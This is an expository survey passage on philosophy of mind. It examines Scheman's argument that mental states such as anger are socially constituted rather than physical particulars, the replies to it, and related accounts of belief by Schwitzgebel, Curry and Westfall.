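Explaining why people hold a view does not show that it is false. A man may believe his daughter is innocent because he loves her, and she may still be innocent. Scheman's account of liberalism and the family would therefore not refute individualism even if every detail of it were correct.

It could still weaken one kind of evidence. Scheman thought that many people accept individualism because it seems obvious. Let T be the claim that individualism is true and O the fact that it seems obvious to people. By Bayes's theorem,

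P(T | O) / P(not-T | O) = [P(T) / P(not-T)] × [P(O | T) / P(O | not-T)].

The last ratio measures how much confidence in individualism should rise because it seems obvious. If individualism would seem obvious with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, the ratio is 3, and the odds in its favor triple. But if politics and upbringing would make it seem obvious to almost everyone whether or not it were true, the second probability might be 0.85. The ratio would then be about 1.06, and the odds would rise by only about 6 percent.

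This is a legitimate use of Scheman's explanations, and it fits her stated aim of showing why philosophers had not thought the assumption needed an argument. It does not affect arguments that do not rely on obviousness, such as Fodor's argument from the number of thoughts people can have. The test also applies to her own side, since a reader who finds it obvious that feelings are social may do so because of political commitments, and would then need another reason to believe it.

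Scheman could accept much of what Antony says. She later called beliefs and emotions particulars herself, while insisting that social meaning makes them the particulars they are. Such particulars would satisfy Antony's definition if psychological theories may quantify over them. The two would then disagree about whether Ann's sleeplessness, speeches and curtness also have a single state behind them, as a sunbather's red, sore skin does. The 1983 argument does not rule this out. *Reply to Louise Antony*, which Scheman published the year after Antony's reply, objects that Antony had missed the point of a separate paper. In that paper, Scheman argued that only strict parallels between the mental and the physical could justify identifying each mental state with a particular physical one. Davidson and Fodor both reject such parallels.

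## Scheman's argument against physicalism, and the replies, 2000 to 2025

In 1983 Scheman left open whether a single bodily state might connect the feelings and acts that people count as a single case of anger. In 2000 she argued against identifying mental states with physical ones in *Feminism in philosophy of mind*, a chapter in a Cambridge volume edited by Miranda Fricker and Jennifer Hornsby. She revised it in 2022 as "Against Physicalism". The argument's main example is an orchestra.

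### A cracked ceiling and a riot

Suppose an orchestra plays so loudly that the hall's ceiling cracks. The performance caused the crack, but only through its sounds. An engineer could explain the damage from the strength of the vibrations and the condition of the plaster, without knowing that the vibrations were music. Heavy machinery could have cracked the ceiling in the same way.

In 1913 the Paris premiere of Igor Stravinsky's ballet *The Rite of Spring* set off an uproar that people still call a riot. Scheman thinks the premiere caused the riot *as a performance*. Vibrations in the air do not explain the uproar, which happened because the audience knew what a ballet was supposed to be like and many of them thought this one was an outrage.

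To identify that performance with a physical event, one would have to decide which of the thousands of movements in the theater belonged to it, including the violinists' bow strokes but not the audience's coughs. If someone dropped a tray of glasses in the foyer just as the score called for a cymbal crash, the two noises might have been equally loud and long, yet only the crash would have been part of the performance. People can tell what belongs to the performance because they understand scores, dancers and audiences, none of which a physicist's description of the evening would mention. Scheman writes that from the standpoint of physics, social events look like "incoherent jumbles or heaps". In her view, a jumble cannot enter as a single item into a causal relation that falls under a law.

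### Adding events together

A physicalist might reply that the jumble is still an event, even if physicists would never have a reason to single it out. This reply relies on a principle about adding events together. If *e* and *f* are events, the principle says, there is also a single event *e + f* that consists of exactly those two. Philosophers call *e + f* the *fusion* of *e* and *f*. With *n* separate events to start from, the number of events is then

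2ⁿ − 1,

because each event can be in a fusion or out of it, and at least one has to be in. Three events give seven. A hundred small movements in a theater give more than 10³⁰, and one of these fusions would contain all the movements that belong to the performance and no others.

Scheman draws on Hornsby's argument against this principle. Balog (1999), reviewing Hornsby's book *Simple Mindedness*, describes one of its examples, the fusion of Julius Caesar's death, the battle of Hastings and a speech by the British politician Edward Heath. Hornsby denies that this fusion is an event, because it did not cause anything. She thinks people identify a decision with an event in the brain only because they assume that all the tiny neural events in the right place at the right time add up to a single event. She thinks Davidson makes the same assumption in his argument for token identity, when he places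 mental causes under strict physical laws.

Balog grants that the Caesar fusion may not be an event, but points out that the identity theory requires fusions to be events only when they occupy the same place and time as mental events. Since mental events have effects, the fusions identical with them would too, so they would pass Hornsby's test.

This reply works well for something short, such as Ann's decision to hang up. It works less well for the premiere, because the coughs happened in the same theater during the same hours. We could exclude them by drawing an intricate region around only the movements that belong to the premiere, but we would first need to know which movements those are. Ann's month of anger raises a similar problem, since it is unclear whether its region includes her jaw, or the hours she spent filling in her tax form. Balog could answer that this is only a problem about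 finding the fusion, which might exist even if no one can find it without everyday psychology.

### From performances to anger

Scheman thinks that understanding emotions, beliefs and intentions is "akin to understanding families, universities, wars, elections". If so, the reasoning about the premiere also applies to Ann:

1. Ann's anger is one thing, and it has effects, such as her hanging up on Ben.
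2. Her feelings, thoughts and acts over the month make up one anger because of what they mean in a social setting.
3. Physics does not deal with such meanings, so in purely physical terms these feelings, thoughts and acts are a jumble.
4. Something is a physical particular only if it counts as one thing in physical terms.
5. So Ann's anger is not a physical particular, and token identity is false.

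The argument depends mostly on step 4. Davidson would reject this step, because he thought an event was physical if it had any physical description at all, however contrived. The step also comes close to a well-known fallacy. Nobody could pick out a thief from a list of people's heights, but the thief may still be the tallest man on the list. Similarly, Ann's anger may still be a physical event even though nobody could pick it out with the concepts of physics.

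The best answer on Scheman's behalf is that the tallest man is already one man, whether we think of him as a thief or as two meters tall. Step 4, by contrast, is about what makes several things into one, not about how people recognize it. If only social meaning unites Ann's speeches, sleeplessness and curtness, then without it there is no single thing for physics to describe, even badly. This will not persuade anyone who accepts that any events whatever have a fusion, because on that view these events always make up one thing. The argument therefore depends on rejecting the fusion principle, which is a claim about all events, not just mental ones.

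Scheman does not think that anger contains a non-physical substance. Her argument also leaves room for global supervenience. If every movement in the 1913 theater had been the same, along with everything people had ever done in connection with ballet, the same performance would have taken place. But like the 1983 argument, this one conflicts with local supervenience. The same leaps and bow strokes might occur in a society without ballet, where they would not make up a performance.

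Scheman also needs mental states to be causes, or step 1 would be false. But she denies that they are causes as physical particulars under physical laws, so she must reject Davidson's premise that a strict law covers every cause and its effect. If that premise were true, the law covering the premiere and the riot would have to describe both in physical terms, and the premiere would then be a physical event. Rejecting the premise is not unreasonable, since Davidson only assumed it.

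### Too many clouds

Step 3 is about more than fuzzy edges. A performance has fuzzy edges, since it may begin when the conductor walks in or when the first note sounds, and no one has to decide which. But clouds also have fuzzy edges, and they are physical objects.

Unger's puzzle was how there can be just one cloud when many slightly different sets of droplets are equally good candidates for being it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several solutions besides his own and Lewis's. Some philosophers accept that there are millions of clouds where we see one. They must then accept millions of people where we see one, since people also have doubtful parts, such as loose skin cells. Hud Hudson pointed out that when Charlie raises her arm, millions of almost identical people must raise theirs, and it is hard to see how more than one of them could be acting freely. P. T. Geach thought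 that two objects could be different collections of droplets and still be the same cloud. Ned Markosian denies that every set of droplets composes an object. He holds that only one set does, and that nothing explains why it is that set and not another. This resembles Hornsby's view that only some events have a fusion, although she at least offered a test.

None of these solutions makes the cloud non-physical. Raven, in *Physicalism and its Challenges in Social Ontology*, suggests that it is enough for the cloud to be physical if the facts about it hold because of facts about water vapor and the like. Scheman's argument against physicalism therefore needs more than the claim that mental states lack sharp boundaries.

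She can say that the cloud has something the premiere lacks. Imagine a cloud with a billion droplets that clearly belong to it and a thousand doubtful ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to include or leave out the doubtful droplets, or about 10³⁰¹ candidates for being the cloud. Yet any two candidates share at least

1,000,000,000 / 1,000,001,000,

or 99.9999 percent, of the droplets in the larger one. We can also explain in physical terms why these are the candidates, since the droplets are packed closely in the middle and thin out toward the edge. Nothing like this distinguishes the cymbal crash from the falling tray.

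Quine's mountain with two peaks is a harder case for Scheman. Whether it is one mountain or two may depend on a convention about how far the ground must drop between peaks, and the candidates, each peak and the whole, are very different. Mountains are still physical, so whether a physical thing counts as one or two can depend on convention. Scheman's best reply is that each peak, and the whole they form, is a connected mass of rock, and the convention selects among masses that already existed.

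Whether Ann's anger is more like the mountain or the premiere depends partly on her brain. Suppose some connected process in her nervous system lasted the whole month, even while she did her taxes, and produced the speeches, the tight jaw and the bad nights. Then step 3 would be false of her anger, even if it were true of every performance. The orchestra example doesn't rule this out, because it shows only how something with effects *could* fail to be a physical particular, not that anger does.

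### Statues and the bronze they consist of

A physicalist could accept Scheman's conclusion about identity and deny that it matters. Raven takes an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which a sculptor makes a statue by joining two halves of bronze and later destroys it completely. The statue and the piece of bronze begin and end together, and are always in exactly the same place. But only the bronze could have survived being squashed into a ball, so they seem to be two things.

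Many philosophers conclude that the bronze *constitutes* the statue without being identical with it. Lynne Rudder Baker built a general account of the world on this relation, and *Lynne Baker on material constitution* quotes her calling it "intermediate between identity and separate existence". Baker thought that human bodies constitute persons in this way. *Constitution, Mechanism, and Downward Causation* explains that she also distinguished things that could exist in a world without believers from things that could not, such as houses, computers and economic recessions. A recession requires people who believe and want things, but no immaterial ingredient.

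On this approach, events in Ann's body could constitute her anger without being identical with it. Balog uses a similar idea against Hornsby, who thought that refuting token identity would refute physicalism. Some philosophers, including Kim and Lewis, think an event is a particular thing having a property at a time. If being in pain and having certain neurons fire are different properties, then having one is a different event from having the other, even when they happen together. The firing can still *realize* the pain, meaning roughly that the pain consists in nothing more. So physicalism of this kind does not require token identity. Schneider, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity*, goes further, arguing that physicalists who do not reduce mental properties to physical ones are not entitled to token identity. If that is right, many physicalists have to agree with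 Scheman in rejecting token identity, but they don't have to agree that physicalism is false.

A defender of Scheman could reply that constitution, as Baker describes it, relates one thing to another. The bronze was a single thing before it constituted anything, but if the movements in the theater are a jumble, no single physical thing is available to constitute the premiere. The physicalist can drop the requirement of a single thing and say that many movements together constitute the premiere, as many players make up an orchestra. Scheman has little reason to object to this unless someone adds that we can learn from physics which movements to include.

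The comparison with statues has another weakness, because a statue is an object and a performance is something people do. Figdor (2013), in *Verbs and Minds*, argues that philosophers habitually treat mental phenomena as objects or properties of objects, when they are activities. Activities are not made of a material in the way a mousetrap is made of wood. A new setting also affects them differently. Wood does not become a new kind of wood when it is used in a mousetrap, but transmission between neurons is a specific kind of transmission, called neurotransmission. By this reasoning, an activity in a new setting often remains the same activity and becomes a more specific version of it.

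This gives an identity theorist an attractive way to handle single acts. When someone raises a hand at an auction, the setting makes the raising a bid, but the raising and the bid are one event. In the same way, Ann's slamming down the phone could be both an angry act and an ordinary movement of her arm. Scheman's argument is therefore weak against identifying single acts with physical events, even when their meaning is social. It is stronger when applied to things with many scattered parts, such as the premiere or a month of anger, because we still have to determine which parts to include.

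### One effect and two causes

Kim's best-known argument makes trouble for anyone who says that mental causes are not physical ones. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes him asking how a mental cause is possible if every physical event has a physical cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sets out the difficulty as four principles that seem unable to be true together. Applied to Ann's hanging up, they are:

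1. Her anger caused her hand to move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and the movement of her hand is a physical event.
3. Her anger is distinct from that physical cause.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, except when separate causes coincide, as when lightning strikes a house just as a dropped match sets fire to it.

Davidson could deny the third principle, at least for mental events, because he identified them with physical events, but Scheman cannot. She could try saying that anger is only part of the cause, which the fourth principle seems to permit, but Kim also stated a stricter version that allows no other cause alongside a sufficient one.

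The second principle is hard to deny. Its supporters appeal to the conservation of energy and to neuroscientists' success in tracing behavior to brain processes. If Ann's anger were an extra force that pushed on her neurons, the energy it added would have to come from somewhere. But Scheman does not treat anger this way in her argument. Similarly, at the premiere, the players' muscles supplied the energy of the sound, and the performance added none.

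The fourth principle remains, and the obvious part to question is its treatment of causes that depend on one another. Two causes of a fire seem like too many when they are unrelated. But Ann's anger depends on what happens in her body, because some of those happenings are parts of it. Balog presses a version of the exclusion problem against Hornsby, whose mental events are neither identical with physical events nor realized by them. A decision about which word to type changes the physical state of a computer, and it would be strange if each such change had two unconnected causes. Scheman can avoid this objection by accepting that mental events depend on physical ones, but she must then reject the fourth principle as false, since Kim meant it to exclude dependent causes too.

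One reason to think it is false is that similar reasoning may threaten the causes that sociologists, economists, biologists and geologists describe, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. When a recession closes a shop, the movements of the owner's hand in locking the door for the last time have sufficient physical causes. If this shows that the recession had no effect, the argument proves too much. A follower of Kim can reply that a landslide, at least, is a large physical event, so describing it in physical terms does not introduce a competing cause. This reply does not obviously work for recessions, or for anger if Scheman is right.

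Another option is that mental causes have only mental effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Devin, whose belief that his gecko has died makes him sad, while his crying has purely physical causes. Scheman might similarly say that the performance caused the riot, one social event causing another, and that physical events caused each blow and each thrown object. But people were hit because the audience hated the ballet, and anyone asking why a particular man had a bruise would accept that as part of the answer.

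The exclusion argument does not favor the constitution view over Scheman's. If the bronze is not identical with the statue, we can ask which of them dented the floor when the statue fell. A physicalist who relies on constitution to answer Scheman must therefore, like Scheman, reject Kim's fourth principle. Only someone who accepts identity can use the exclusion argument against her without also having to answer it.

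### Facts instead of things

Most of the argument so far has been about whether a mental state is a physical *thing*. Raven suggests that physicalists who want to account for the social world should talk about facts. On this version of physicalism, every fact is either physical or *grounded* in physical facts, meaning it holds because of them. Grounding is meant to be stronger than supervenience. By the usual definitions, every fact supervenes on itself and on any necessary truth, such as 0 = 0, but neither explains why the fact holds.

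A physicalist who talks about facts does not need to find a single physical item for each social one. Raven imagines twelve people who start a comedy troupe on Monday and another on Tuesday. Neither troupe uses props or costumes, but the second refuses to use obscenities. Because the troupes have the same members and no equipment, it is hard to identify each with a different physical thing. A physicalist about facts can point instead to different facts about what the twelve said and did on the two days. Likewise, in the case of the premiere, the fact that a performance took place could be grounded in the leaps, the bow strokes, the printed scores and the past behavior of ballet audiences, even if these do not add up to any one physical event.

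If Scheman's argument works, it refutes token identity but not this form of physicalism. On this form of physicalism, every fact about Ann's anger holds because of physical facts about Ann, Ben and the society around them, and Scheman has not shown otherwise. She could fairly answer that this doctrine is much weaker than the one philosophers of mind were defending when she began writing. Physicalists who defend only this claim about facts have given up the claim that neuroscientists could someday point to Ann's anger.

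Physicalists also face a problem that Raven considers harder than fuzzy edges. Suppose a piece of paper is a dollar because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing printed it. It is also a fact that being printed there makes something a dollar, and Raven calls facts of this kind *setup facts*. There would be setup facts about anger too, such as the fact that bad nights and curtness after a betrayal amount to anger in a society like Ann's. A physicalist must say either that such a fact is physical or that physical facts ground it.

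It does not look physical, because it is partly about anger and society, but it is not clear what could ground it. Some philosophers hold that whatever physical facts ground a social fact also ground the fact that they ground it. Others believe that facts about what something essentially is are not the sort of facts that have grounds. Raven does not think the matter is settled.

This may be the most promising way to develop Scheman's complaint. Her point would be that a complete list of physical facts leaves out what connects them with anger. But the same difficulty arises for any explanation of something non-physical in physical terms, since the explanation has to mention the thing it explains. Raven suspects that many of the problems social facts raise for physicalism are general ones of this kind. If so, a physicalist who could explain why certain neural activity is painful would probably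 know how to answer Scheman too. Without such an explanation, physicalists would be in difficulty even if humans had never formed societies.

### Whether feminists should be materialists

Scheman's reasons for opposing physicalism were also political. Besides Wittgenstein's remark about processes and states, the 2000 version of *Feminism in philosophy of mind* has an epigraph from the feminist philosopher María Lugones, who wants to see "plurality stressed in the very structure of a theory". Scheman thinks reductive physicalists cannot give illuminating explanations of things that matter to feminists, such as genders and the ways people understand their situations, and she concludes that feminists should oppose physicalism.

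Droege's *Why Feminists Should be Materialists and Vice Versa*, the chapter after Scheman's in the 2022 volume, defends the opposite conclusion. Droege agrees with much of what Scheman says about explanation. She does not believe that a physical explanation is always the most fundamental or the most useful, and she warns against letting physical accounts crowd out social and political ones. But she thinks it is valuable to know what physical forces are at work when people interact with the world and each other. Her materialism is non-reductive, so she can accept that a neuroscientist's account of Ann would not replace the one Ann's sister gives.

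Droege and Scheman therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Scheman denies that anger is a physical particular, and a non-reductive materialist does not have to say that it is. In practice, though, a follower of Droege would expect research on stress or sleep to improve our understanding of Ann's anger, while a follower of Scheman may worry that such research changes the subject. Scheman's argument gives this worry only limited support, because even if the premiere was not a physical event, it helps to know that the hall was hot or that the people at the back could not hear.

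Droege's argument for the other half of her title, that materialists should be feminists, is about method. She thinks feminist philosophers are experienced in communicating across worldviews and prefer dialogue to debate, which should help when philosophers work with neuroscientists. She also complains that philosophers of mind value logical analysis too highly.

Holroyd (2025), reviewing the volume in *Mind*, welcomes the exchange but finds problematic both chapters' assumption that feminists, as feminists, should hold a particular view about the mind and the physical world. Attention to social life and power can support arguments on either side, as Scheman and Droege show, and Antony has defended individualism as a feminist. Holroyd also thinks that other chapters show how much logical analysis can contribute to feminist philosophy.

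Holroyd raises a related difficulty in discussing another chapter, in which Keya Maitra argues that feminists need an externalist theory of what thoughts are about. Holroyd's example is a person in Britain who says "I support Palestine Action" in August 2025, when the law treated that group as a terrorist organization. If laws and institutions help determine what the speaker thinks, the thought might be one of support for terrorists even if the speaker doesn't intend to support terrorism. Holroyd doubts that this result is liberating, and points out that people sometimes need to insist that what they mean differs from what others take them to mean.

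The example is about the content of thoughts, not whether they are physical. But Scheman faces a similar difficulty with the woman in the consciousness-raising group if everyone in her town thinks wives have nothing to resent.

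## Belief and emotion as products of everyday practice, 2002 to 2025

Scheman argued mainly about what mental states are not. If Ann's anger is not a physical item, what has to be true of Ann for "Ann is angry with Ben" to be correct? Since 2000, several philosophers have given detailed answers to such questions, most of them about belief.

### Fitting a stereotype

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000, published in a journal in 2002), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel revived *dispositionalism*, Ryle's idea that to believe something is to be disposed to do certain things. Schwitzgebel's version begins with stereotypes, which are clusters of properties that people associate with a thing. Tigers stereotypically have stripes and four legs, but a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger.

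The stereotype for a belief is a cluster of dispositions to act, feel and think in certain ways. People expect someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge to say so if asked, to look there when she wants a beer, to be surprised if the beer is gone, and to conclude that there is something in the fridge. Having the belief means matching this stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, so a person can sincerely say that there is beer in the fridge and still lack some of the other dispositions.

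A person can fail to match the pattern for a belief and still hold it. If Joe keeps quiet about the beer in his fridge when guests arrive because he is stingy, he still believes that it is there. In other cases, it is unclear whether the person has the belief. Joe may know that his fridge is full of Budweiser but not know that Budweiser is a beer. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate these cases. He compares the problem with traffic in Los Angeles, which slows at five o'clock on weekdays unless there is a holiday, a freak snowstorm, an invasion or some other exception from a list that nobody can complete.

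Ryle's critics had objected that behavior and mental states can each occur without the other. Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but never show it. This is less of a problem for Schwitzgebel, because his stereotypes include dispositions to have feelings and he does not try to define beliefs without mentioning other mental states. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) extends the account to all kinds of attitudes, including being angry with someone. If Ann hid her anger from everybody, she would fit much of the stereotype because she would still lie awake composing speeches.

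### Geraldine and her son

In one of Schwitzgebel's cases, Geraldine's teenage son, Adam, smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticizes a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has a drug problem. When he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials. She would tell her therapist that he smokes, then take it back when her mood changed.

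Schwitzgebel holds that she is in between believing that Adam smokes and not believing it. If we said instead that her belief changes with the situation, it would be hard to say what she believes while she is working on a client's accounts and not thinking about Adam. We could know everything about her and still have no simple answer to whether she believes he smokes, because there is no further fact beyond her dispositions.

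Nor is Geraldine merely unsure. Suppose she would put the chance that Adam smokes at 95% in some situations and at 5% in others, and that she spends 61% of her time in situations of the confident kind. Her average confidence is then

0.61 × 0.95 + 0.39 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60.

A mother who always put the chance at 60% would have the same average. But she would neither accuse nor defend Adam with conviction, and Geraldine does both.

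The best description of an in-between case can depend on why someone asks. A child reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but has no clear idea who the Pilgrims were. Her teacher might say she believes it when predicting her score on a test of dates, but say she doesn't when discussing what she understands. The child's state of mind is the same in both conversations. Ann may be a similar case in her fifth week. Her sister could call her angry when deciding whether to invite her and Ben to the same party, but say she is over it when asked how Ann has been sleeping.

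This account supports only part of the socially situated view. Ordinary people's expectations group Ann's dispositions as anger, and Schwitzgebel notes that people press one another to fit the stereotypes. Someone who loves ice cream on some days and detests it on others, for no apparent reason, makes us uneasy. But whether Ann has the dispositions does not depend on her neighbours' opinions. Her copy on the empty planet would feel and do the same things in the same circumstances, and we could apply our stereotype of anger to it. The grouping also need not come from everyday life. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) allows for stereotypes that scientists construct.

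Dispositionalism has more definite consequences for counting beliefs. Going to the fridge for a drink is part of the stereotype both for believing that there is beer in the fridge and for believing that there is something cold to drink in it. Because the stereotypes overlap, a person's dispositions cannot be divided so that each belongs to only one belief. Asking how many beliefs Ann has may then be like asking how many personality traits she has.

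Schwitzgebel calls his dispositional account of belief superficial, in contrast to "deep" accounts, which identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern in what a person does and feels. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject his account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, criticize both dispositionalism and the theory of inner representations. They think that when people ascribe beliefs, they use an idealized but indispensable model of one another's unconscious dispositions rather than report robust states that endure inside a person.

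### The color of a dress

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, gives interpreters a larger role than Schwitzgebel does. The physical property most closely tied to an object's color is its reflectance, the share of light that it reflects at each wavelength. But two surfaces with different reflectances can look exactly alike, and one surface can look different to different viewers. In the 2010s a photograph of a striped dress became famous because about 60% of people saw the stripes as white and gold and about 30% saw them as blue and black. Only about 1% could see it both ways. One theory holds that color is a relation between an object and those who see it, so that

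color = f(reflectance, perceiver, viewing conditions).

Curry proposes something similar for the beliefs that people ascribe to one another:

belief = g(dispositions, interpreter's model of belief).

Different sets of dispositions can amount to the same belief. In a café, Delia orders a dark roast and warns her three-year-old son Roger that it is hot. Mo, the barista, knows the temperature, the beans and who made the mug. Roger calls every drinking vessel a mug and has only a rough idea of heat. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug, but they infer different things from it. Only Roger, for example, might conclude that every glass in the café is dangerous. Curry thinks they have the same belief in that each fits an interpreter's model of someone who holds it.

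A single set of dispositions can also amount to different beliefs. Curry returns to Dennett's case of Ella, in which Brown and Jones know all her dispositions and predict her equally well but disagree about what she believes. Curry supplies a reason for their disagreement. Brown takes people at their word unless there is evidence against it. Jones is convinced that natural selection has made it impossible to believe that one ought to kill oneself, so he treats Ella's remarks as confusion about what she believes. Dennett concluded that no deeper fact could settle which of them is right. Curry holds that there are two facts. Ella believes one thing for Brown and another for Jones, just as the dress in the photograph is white and gold for some viewers and blue and black for others.

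The comparison is weakest here, because the two groups who saw the photograph meant the same thing by "blue". Brown and Jones agree about everything Ella does, feels and would do, so they may differ only over how to use the word "believe". Curry's view also has an uncomfortable consequence if it holds for emotions too. Suppose that the family of the woman in the consciousness-raising group knew all her dispositions but had a model of anger on which contented wives are merely tired. If their model worked well for prediction, it would be true for the group that she was angry and true for the family that she was not, and neither could correct the other.

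Curry's other main proposal does not require this relativism. He distinguishes *attitudes* of belief, which people ascribe in everyday life, from *cognitive states* of belief, which some scientists posit as working parts of the mind. Such cognitive states, if they exist, produce behavior. Attitudes are patterns that people use to explain, predict, guide and judge one another. Even if scientists discovered that no cognitive state resembles a belief, Mo would still believe that the coffee was hot.

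On this arrangement, Fodor and the interpretationists are each right about something, but it also creates a problem. Davidson wanted to know whether Ann hung up out of anger or because of the burning pan. If attitudes do not produce behavior, the answer has to come from her cognitive states, and there may be none that corresponds to her anger. Curry thinks that ordinary people seldom regard beliefs as inner causes, but the stories of Alice and Inspector Clouseau suggest otherwise.

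### Making oneself readable

People may fit one another's models of them so well partly because they work at it. *Mindshaping* is the process by which people make one another's minds conform to shared expectations, through imitation, teaching, praise, blame and the stories they tell about themselves. The philosopher Victoria McGeer has stressed that everyday psychology regulates people as well as describing them, and Tadeusz Zawidzki based a theory of human social life on mindshaping in a 2013 book.

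When Ann was four and hit her cousin, her mother might have said that she was cross because he had taken her toy, and that cross people use words. Ann would have learned from this what anger is about, what excuses it, and what angry people do next. As an adult, telling her sister that she is angry with Ben shapes her behavior in a similar way. If Ann then had a cheerful lunch with Ben, her sister would want an explanation. Ann can avoid having to give one by behaving as an angry friend should, which makes her easier to predict.

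As Curry recounts it, Zawidzki's theory is that our ancestors shaped one another's minds before they learned to read them. Imitation and shared norms made people more alike, which made it feasible to work out what somebody believed. Many psychologists suppose the opposite order, in which mind reading came first and made cooperation and teaching possible. Zawidzki suggests that people first ascribed full-blown beliefs to restore their standing after they seemed to have broken a commitment. Ben would be doing this if he said he had believed that Ann's secret was already out. The theory is hard to test because our ancestors' ascriptions of belief left no physical traces.

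Curry adds that fruits and the color vision of primates probably evolved together. Primates that could pick out ripe fruit ate better, and plants whose fruit *looked* red to them had their seeds carried further. Our ancestors would similarly have benefited from living in patterns that others could recognize, since people trust those they understand with food, promises and babies. Curry concludes that these patterns exist for the benefit of interpreters, and that a world without interpreters might contain cognitive states but no attitudes.

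There is better evidence that classifying people changes them in the present. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this process a *looping effect*. Curry's *How scientific psychology shapes minds* follows Hacking's account of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Adults once called certain children fidgety. Clinicians in the twentieth century called them hyperactive, and schools put some of them in bare classrooms with few distractions. Later clinicians decided that the underlying problem was poor attention and directed treatment at that. In Hacking's view, each label changed how adults treated the children and therefore how the children behaved, so children diagnosed today may differ from the fidgety children of the past.

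Curry gives a similar account of intelligence tests. Over the twentieth century, armies, universities and employers came to rely on IQ scores, and ordinary people came to think of intelligence as what the tests measure. Each generation in industrial countries scored higher than the one before. Curry thinks scores rose partly because people cultivated the abilities the tests reward. Other researchers credit schooling and nutrition, and the rise alone does not show how much each factor contributed.

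### From shaped minds to constructed kinds

Westfall, in *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds*, argues that anyone who thinks mindshaping is widespread should also think that psychological kinds are *socially constructed*, meaning that they depend on how the members of a society think and act. He adapts an account of race and gender by the philosopher Ron Mallon. In outline, the argument is:

1. The members of a society share conceptions of belief, anger and other psychological kinds, and everyone knows that the others share them.
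2. People use these conceptions to teach one another, to reward those who conform and to correct those who do not.
3. As a result, people who count as angry, or as believing something, come to have more in common, and the resemblance lasts.
4. The kinds can then explain and predict what people do.
5. Kinds that come to matter in this way are socially constructed.
6. So belief, anger and similar kinds are socially constructed.

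Westfall does not conclude that they are unreal. He thinks we should accept that a kind exists if our best explanations in the social sciences need it. Whether the kind is constructed is a separate question about what it depends on. Money, for example, is socially constructed, but it would be hard to explain why people go to work without mentioning it.

The argument also allows people to be wrong about mental states. Westfall borrows the philosopher Brian Epstein's idea that facts about a society set the standards something must meet to belong to a kind. Whether something meets those standards is a further fact. A forged banknote does not become money when a shopkeeper accepts it. Similarly, a whole family could be wrong about whether someone was angry, even though they helped to maintain the standards for anger.

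Westfall thinks constructionism is compatible with almost any view of what goes on in the brain. If Fodor is right, psychologists may need a kind of belief that consists of inner sentences, while social scientists need a more abstract kind that anyone who acts and argues in the right ways has. If the Churchlands are right and the brain contains nothing like a belief, people could still construct beliefs out of what it does contain, much as they make money out of paper that has no value of its own.

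Practice might even divide one cognitive kind into two social kinds. Westfall cites the philosopher Evan Westra, who distinguishes everyday beliefs, such as the belief that a shop is open, from beliefs people profess to show their group membership. A group will punish hypocrisy about these professed beliefs much more harshly than a mistake about opening hours. Even if the brain stored both kinds in the same way, these different social pressures could make people hold and use them differently.

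The argument may count too many things as real psychological kinds. Westfall points out that some people describe themselves by their star signs and act accordingly, and that friends who tell someone she is being a "classic Libra" may be shaping her. If this kind of influence is enough, being a Libra could become a real psychological kind in some circles. Dennett had used astrology as his example of a pattern that does not exist. Westfall leaves open whether there is a principled way to exclude such kinds.

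The harder problem is in step 5. For centuries farmers bred sheepdogs to be alike and trained them to meet shared expectations, and we can now explain and predict a good deal about a sheepdog from its breed. But a sheepdog is a physical thing, and would still be one if every farmer vanished. Showing that a practice has made the members of a kind more alike does not show that they depend on the practice to be what they are.

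### Causing, sorting and making true

Three claims about everyday practice are easy to confuse. The weakest is that practice *causes* people's minds to be as they are. The evidence on mindshaping and looping effects supports this claim, and everyone in the dispute can accept it. An insulationist, for example, can say that Ann's mother and sister helped to produce a state in her, just as a cook helps to produce a stomach ache.

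A stronger claim is that practice determines *which kinds there are*. Ann's sleeplessness and curtness might not form a natural group, and another society might sort the same episodes differently. But even if convention defines a kind, whether something belongs to it can be independent of us. People decided how long a foot is, yet a mountain on an uninhabited planet can be ten thousand feet high. If anger is like this, Ann's copy on the empty planet could be angry by our standards, even though no one there had set any.

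The strongest claim is that practice helps to make a *particular* ascription true. A piece of paper exactly like a banknote would not be money on the empty planet, because being money requires a place in a system of exchange. Scheman holds that being angry is like this, and Curry holds something similar about belief. This is the only claim that directly conflicts with the view that Ann's state would be anger whatever her social surroundings. Westfall's comparison with money suggests this claim, but his argument from mindshaping supports the weaker claims much better. Defending the strongest claim requires a further reason to think that anger is more like money than like height, such as Scheman's argument that only social meaning unites Ann's feelings and acts.

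### Anger in the body and the brain

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett defends a version of the strongest claim on scientific grounds. On Barrett's theory, as Westfall explains it, before a person applies any concepts to her experience, it consists only of bodily sensations and of feeling more or less good or bad and more or less aroused. These do not determine which emotion she has. She automatically uses the situation and the concepts she has learned to categorize the experience as, for example, sadness or fear, and categorizing it this way makes it that emotion. Barrett compares this to how the same plant can be a weed in one garden and a flower in another.

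The theory as stated seems to leave no room for error, because if taking oneself to be angry makes one angry, nobody can be wrong about it. Ann may have automatically categorized her state as "anger" even though she told her sister she was "disappointed", so her remark is not a clear counterexample. But the woman in the consciousness-raising group seems to have categorized her evenings as tiredness for years, so on this theory she was not angry. Barrett also writes that, for emotions, accuracy has only a social meaning. Westfall recommends dropping both ideas. On his revised version, people learn emotion concepts from one another, society's standards determine what counts as anger, and a person has no special authority over whether she meets them.

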